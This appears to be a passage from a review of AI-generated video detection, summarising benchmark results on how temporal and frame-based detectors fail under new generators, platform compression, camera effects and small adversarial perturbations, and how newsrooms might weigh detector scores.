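Progress in video generation explains only part of the disagreement. Text2Video-Zero, an early system, was too chaotic for D3, and smoother successors made over-regularity a useful sign. But inconsistency persists in newer systems, since the vanishing-point results include Sora 2 and Veo 3, both from 2025. Over-regularity also does not fade steadily with newer models. ATSS struggled with the original Sora, but D3 had an AP of 99.91% on it in its original test and 87.71% in the rerun. Most clips in the over-regularity tests come from generators of 2023 and 2024, such as ModelScope and LaVie, so the tests are weak evidence of how strong the sign is in the newest generators.

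## Why temporal detectors fail outside their own tests

D3, MTOR and similar detectors did well on clean clips, mostly from older generators. A clip that reaches a newsroom may come from a newer generator, and several apps may have compressed it. Its uploader may also have altered it to fool a detector.

### The Reality Perception Gap

In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a test from such clips. About 70% of its 10,000 videos are fake. The generators Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX-2 made some of them by animating the first frames of real videos. Other tools extended real footage, relit it or replaced a person in it. More than half of the source footage shows subjects such as crime, disasters, surveillance and war. The team then put every clip through 1 to 20 rounds of compression that imitate six platforms, including WhatsApp and TikTok. To remove shortcuts,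 they matched the lengths of real and fake clips, gave them the same frame rate and deleted their metadata.

A detector that often accuses real footage is of little use, so the strictest measure is the share of fakes it catches while wrongly flagging only 1% of real clips. Random scores would catch 1%. None of the 18 detectors caught more than 15%. These six include the best on each measure:

| Detector | Main evidence | AUC | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
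| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3 | How evenly the clip changes | 0.693 | 1.3% |
| Ivy-xDetector | Judgement of a vision-language model | 0.649 | 3.0% |
| WaveRep | Fine detail within frames | 0.638 | 14.1% |
| Skyra-RL | Judgement of a vision-language model | 0.600 | 11.4% |
| SPLIT | Local incoherence and roughness over time | 0.568 | 0.9% |
| STALL | Probability of frames and transitions | 0.517 | 0.6% |

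D3 has the best AUC, but at the strict setting it does no better than chance because it ranks many real clips among the most likely to be fake. At its default cutoff, it flagged 73.9% of the fakes and 43.9% of the real clips.

People did no better. On 22 of the clips, 212 students and 13 specialists were right 54.7% of the time, barely above the 54.5% they would have scored by calling every clip fake.

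### New generators, compression and camera effects

To find out why the detectors fail, Liu and colleagues tested some of them on an older benchmark, on their own clips before compression, and on the same clips after up to 30 rounds of compression. Any drop in performance between the last two conditions must come from the compression.

WaveRep's AUC was 0.98 on the older benchmark and 0.93 on the new clips before compression, but it fell almost to 0.5 within five rounds of compression. Platforms compress video by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice, and WaveRep relies on that detail. Much of its 14.1% probably comes from the clips with only one round of compression, which make up 40% of the benchmark. Skyra-RL's AUC fell more because of the new material than because of compression, dropping from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression and by only another 0.06 afterwards. The new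 clips differ from the old ones in both generator and subject, so the test doesn't show which mattered more.

D3 stayed near 0.69 in every condition, including the older benchmark. Compression leaves the broad changes between frames intact, so a temporal detector can still work on reposted video. But D3's AUC on GenVideo was 0.977 in its original test, so it had already lost most of its advantage before any reposting. Liu and colleagues note that real and generated clips in earlier collections often differ in frame rate or compression format, which can make detectors look better than they are.

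Camera effects cause the opposite error, in which a detector flags real footage. When a lens keeps refocusing, the picture repeatedly blurs and sharpens. A rolling shutter records a frame line by line, so fast objects lean to one side. Poor light adds grain that differs from frame to frame. On real clips with such effects, D3's false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher than on ordinary real clips, and SPLIT's was 19.5 points higher. Liu and colleagues explain that temporal detectors measure changes between frames, and the camera alters those changes even when nothing unusual happens in the scene.

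This doesn't fully explain D3's errors. D3 flags clips that change too evenly, and a lens that keeps refocusing should make the changes less even. Grain could have the opposite effect. Its pattern is new in every frame, so it contributes a similar amount to every difference between frames. Because the grain is independent of the scene, the total difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared contributions. Suppose the scene alone produces distances of 1 and 3 between successive frames, and the grain contributes 4. The totals are √(1² + 4²) = 4.1 and √(3² + 4²) = 5. The gap between the distances shrinks from 2 to 0.9, so the clip seems to change more evenly. The clips with camera effects also came from different footage than the ordinary ones, and may show calmer scenes. Filming the same scene with and without each effect would show whether the effects themselves cause the errors.

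### Rankings that depend on the generator

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) introduced the older benchmark, AIGVDBench, in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*. It covers 31 generators and 33 detectors, and stores all videos in the same compression format. In the main test, the team trained detectors on clips from one generator, Open-Sora, and tested them on clips from the others. The table gives AUC for six of the detectors. Effort and ForgeLens classify single frames, DeCoF checks for inconsistency between frames, and the other three are general video networks.

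| Detector | 20 open models (average) | 11 closed models (average) | CausVid | Jimeng |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ForgeLens | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Effort | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| UniFormerV2 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| I3D | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| DeCoF | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| TimeSformer | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The last four detectors are nearly tied on the open models but up to 26 points apart on the closed ones. DeCoF beats UniFormerV2 on CausVid but does much worse on Jimeng, where its AUC of 0.32 is worse than guessing. Some of these reversals may reflect differences in content or resolution more than how the models generate video, because Ma and colleagues restricted neither when collecting the closed models' clips, while the real clips all come from one collection.

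Better generators weren't consistently harder to detect. When Ma and colleagues trained three detectors on clips from one text-to-video model at a time, two of them detected VideoCrafter's clips most easily, but the third, I3D, did not.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, suggest that detectors transfer poorly partly because they learn features specific to the generators they were trained on. They took a detector trained on ten generators and fitted a simple classifier to its features, using five clips per generator. The classifier identified the right generator 73.9% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A training method that disturbs such features cut this to 43.4% and raised the share of fakes caught from unfamiliar generators by about 10 percentage points. However, disturbing the most generator-specific features indiscriminately made detection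 worse, evidently because some of them also carry evidence that a clip is fake.

### Movement lost in an average

Image-based detectors lead both groups in the table, which is odd if the best evidence lies between frames. *Rethinking the Readout* (Cui, Qin and colleagues, July 2026) traces the problem to the last step of a video network, called the readout. The network computes features for every patch of every frame, and the readout combines them into a single list for the whole clip, typically by averaging. Averaging works well for recognizing actions, but it lets small local changes cancel out. If a feature rises by 3 in one patch and falls by 3 in another, the average change is 0. Averaging the sizes of the changes instead gives 3.

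Cui and colleagues measured how much features changed in 63,000 test videos. When they measured each patch separately, features changed 20% less in generated clips than in real ones, but when they averaged across patches, the difference was only 13%. The patches in generated clips also changed in more similar ways. Both findings support the view that generated video is too regular.

The replacement readout records the sizes of the changes and weights each patch partly by how much it changes. With this readout, the video network VideoMAE reached an AUC of 0.953 on AIGVDBench's open models without retraining the network itself. With a standard readout, it reached 0.898 without retraining and 0.883 with it.

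Most of the gain comes from keeping the patches separate, and less from measuring change explicitly. In shorter training runs, the full readout scored 0.943, a readout of the patch features with no explicit measure of change scored 0.917, and the sizes of the changes alone scored 0.791. Cui and colleagues expect the method to weaken if a generator adds realistic jitter.

Detector rankings can change with the training data. When the detectors were rerun with training clips from three generators instead of one, DeCoF's average on the open models rose from 0.83 to 0.92, while UniFormerV2's fell from 0.83 to 0.76.

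### Hiding fakes and framing real footage

Nobody tried to fool the detectors in the tests so far. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the person who uploads a political video tries to. The uploader can alter a fake so that a detector passes it (evasion) or alter real footage so that a detector flags it (framing). Framing would help a politician dismiss a genuine recording as AI.

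The benchmark has 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians in nine kinds of scene, such as speeches, debates and protests. Eight open generators made the clips from the same 1,350 prompts. The 2,632 real clips come from the White House, the US State Department, the US Senate, the Kremlin, recordings of demonstrations and a few other sources. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained most detectors on AIGVDBench and none on political video. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the real clips.

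The attacks had small budgets. One grey level, out of 255, is the smallest change a stored pixel can undergo. The table gives the percentage of clips flagged:

| Detector | Fakes, no attack | Fakes, 1 level | Fakes, 2 levels | Real clips, 1 level | Real clips, 2 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| ReStraV | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 98.6 | 100 |
| CLIP probe (single frames) | 36.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
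| STREAM (compressed file) | 30.9 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| STREAM-MV (motion vectors) | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| MV-MobileNet (motion vectors) | 8.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 34.8 | 49.3 |
| Mavali R4 (built to resist attacks) | 39.4 | 33.9 | 28.9 | 21.7 | 30.4 |
| Tau-Anchor | 77.9 | 73.1 | 66.8 | 12.4 | 14.1 |

A change of one level made four detectors miss every fake and flag nearly every real clip as fake. Testing only for evasion would not have revealed the false alarms.

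The temporal detectors D3 and ReStraV failed before any attack, with AUCs of 0.475 and 0.448. Frame rate explains part of the failure. The detectors received generated clips at about 8 frames per second and real ones at 6 to 10. Among White House clips, D3's AUC was 0.62 for those sampled at exactly 8 frames per second and 0.35 for the rest.

Detectors also raised too many false alarms when there was no attack. With thresholds set to flag 5% of real clips on AIGVDBench, the published detectors that need training flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political clips. For State Department footage, the range was 15.9% to 25.9%.

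### Margin and reach

Cakiroglu and colleagues explain these failures with two quantities. A clip's margin is the distance between its score s and the threshold τ. The reach r(ε) is the furthest that any change within the budget ε can move the score towards the threshold. A fake therefore stays flagged exactly when

s − τ ≥ r(ε)

For a real clip that the detector passes, the margin is τ − s and has to be larger than the reach.

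Suppose the threshold is 5 and a fake scores 8, a margin of 3. If a change of one level can lower the score by at most 0.5, the fake stays flagged. On CivicBench, this maximum drop, or reach, grew almost in proportion to the budget, the number of levels an attacker may change. Four levels could therefore lower the score by about 2, and the fake would stay flagged up to about 3/0.5 = 6 levels. Cakiroglu and colleagues call this number the break budget. Under evasion, the median break budget was 6.8 levels for Tau-Anchor and 0.08 for STREAM, far below the smallest possible change of one level.

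The rule only restates what a threshold does, applied to the worst version of a clip that an attacker could produce. The steady growth is the useful finding because it lets researchers use a test at one level to predict the damage at four. For Tau-Anchor and related detectors, the predicted share of clips that lose their label was within 11 percentage points of the measured share. The measured reach is a minimum, since a better attack might move the score further.

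A detector can resist attacks through larger margins or a smaller reach, and reach made the greater difference in a test on AIGVDBench. The test compared two detectors that used the same kind of simple classifier on different image encoders, one ordinary and one pretrained on attacked images. Their margins were about equal, but the reach was 132 times smaller with the second encoder.

### Why motion vectors are fragile

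To save space, a video file describes most frames as changes to an earlier one. For each block of pixels, the encoder finds the most similar block in the earlier frame and stores its offset, called a motion vector. Some detectors use these vectors as a summary of motion that takes little computation to obtain. These detectors can seem robust because a standard gradient attack can't compute gradients through the search for the most similar block.

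The search picks the block with the lowest cost, which is the average absolute difference between the pixels of the two blocks. If an attacker may change each pixel in both frames by ε, any cost can rise or fall by at most 2ε. The best match could become worse by 2ε while the runner-up improves by 2ε. The vector is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap g between their costs satisfies

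g > 4ε

If an attack changes each pixel by at most one grey level, a block's motion vector is guaranteed to stay the same only when the gap between its best and second-best matches is more than 4. The median gap was only 0.15 to 0.34 in CivicBench and two general collections, for both real and generated clips. Several offsets fit almost equally well, as expected for a patch of plain wall or sky. Only 5% to 11% of blocks had a guaranteed vector.

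A block without the guarantee may still keep its vector, because the bound assumes the worst case. Many changes would also shift the vector by only one pixel. But even for shifts of at least two pixels, the median gap was only 0.49 to 1.20 in the general collections.

The results mostly agree with this analysis. MV-MobileNet caught 56.9% of fakes on AIGVDBench without an attack and 5.7% at two levels. Its detection rate fell much less on GenVidBench, from 95.6% to 72.0%, so unstable vectors don't always change a detector's verdict.

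### Tau-Anchor

Tau-Anchor is Cakiroglu and colleagues' own detector. It takes the encoder pretrained on attacked images and trains it further on attacked real and generated clips. An additional loss pushes fakes near the threshold further above it.

With the attack at two grey levels, Tau-Anchor flagged 66.8% of all the fakes, while the best published detector, Mavali R4, flagged 28.9%. Much of this gap existed before the attack. Tau-Anchor still flagged 86% of the fakes it had caught on clean video, and Mavali R4 still flagged 73% of those it had caught. On the 185 real clips used to test framing, Tau-Anchor's false alarm rate rose from 8% to 14% at two grey levels and to 22% at four.

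This robustness doesn't come from temporal cues. Tau-Anchor encodes each of 11 frames separately and averages the results, so shuffling the frames wouldn't change the score. The main comparison includes no temporal detector trained on attacked clips, which leaves open whether temporal evidence could be made equally robust.

The new loss also contributes less than the encoder and the training on attacked clips. With the same encoder, a standard form of training on attacked clips matched the new loss at two levels and did slightly worse at four. Without further training of the encoder, a simple classifier caught only 18.2% of clean fakes.

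Tau-Anchor still performs worse on generators unlike those it was trained on. When Cakiroglu and colleagues trained it on GenVidBench, whose generators date from 2023, its AUC on CivicBench fell from 0.941 to 0.791, slightly below STREAM's 0.805. On external political footage with 71 real statements, its AUC was 0.715, compared with at most 0.462 for the published detectors.

### Using a detector's score

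The share of flagged videos that are actually fake depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 uploads are fake, and its detector performs as WaveRep did in Liu and colleagues' test. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag 14 fakes and 99 real videos, so only about one in eight flagged videos would be fake. D3 at its default cutoff would flag 74 fakes and more than 4,300 real videos.

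The clips a fact-checker sees are more likely to be fake. If half of 200 disputed clips are fake, the WaveRep-like detector would flag 14 fakes and one real clip, so a flag would be fairly strong evidence that a clip is fake. A pass would be almost no evidence that a clip is real, because 86 of the 185 unflagged clips would be fake. A flag would also lose its value if someone had altered a real clip to trigger it.

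In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore accept a detector's score as a reason to review a clip sooner but consider it far too weak for a public accusation. They also recommend judging a detector by the relevant setting where it performs worst, instead of by its average. For a newsroom, that setting could be reposted phone footage of a night-time protest. On the political clips, detectors set to flag 5% of real clips flagged two to three times as many, so the threshold needs checking on such footage too.

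Finding the earliest copy of a clip also helps. The original upload may keep fine detail that reposting destroys, and if a trusted source holds the recording, its copy can expose a framed version. Compression on upload is not a dependable defence, since 74% of the successful evasions against STREAM and 84% of those against Tau-Anchor survived re-encoding at a standard quality. Compression does, however, weaken the protection of many photographs.

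Signed provenance records, which document a file's origin and edits, provide evidence that doesn't depend on how a clip looks. They help only if the tools and platforms that handle the file preserve them. Jia and colleagues point out that a valid record can support a file's chain of custody without proving that the event it shows happened.
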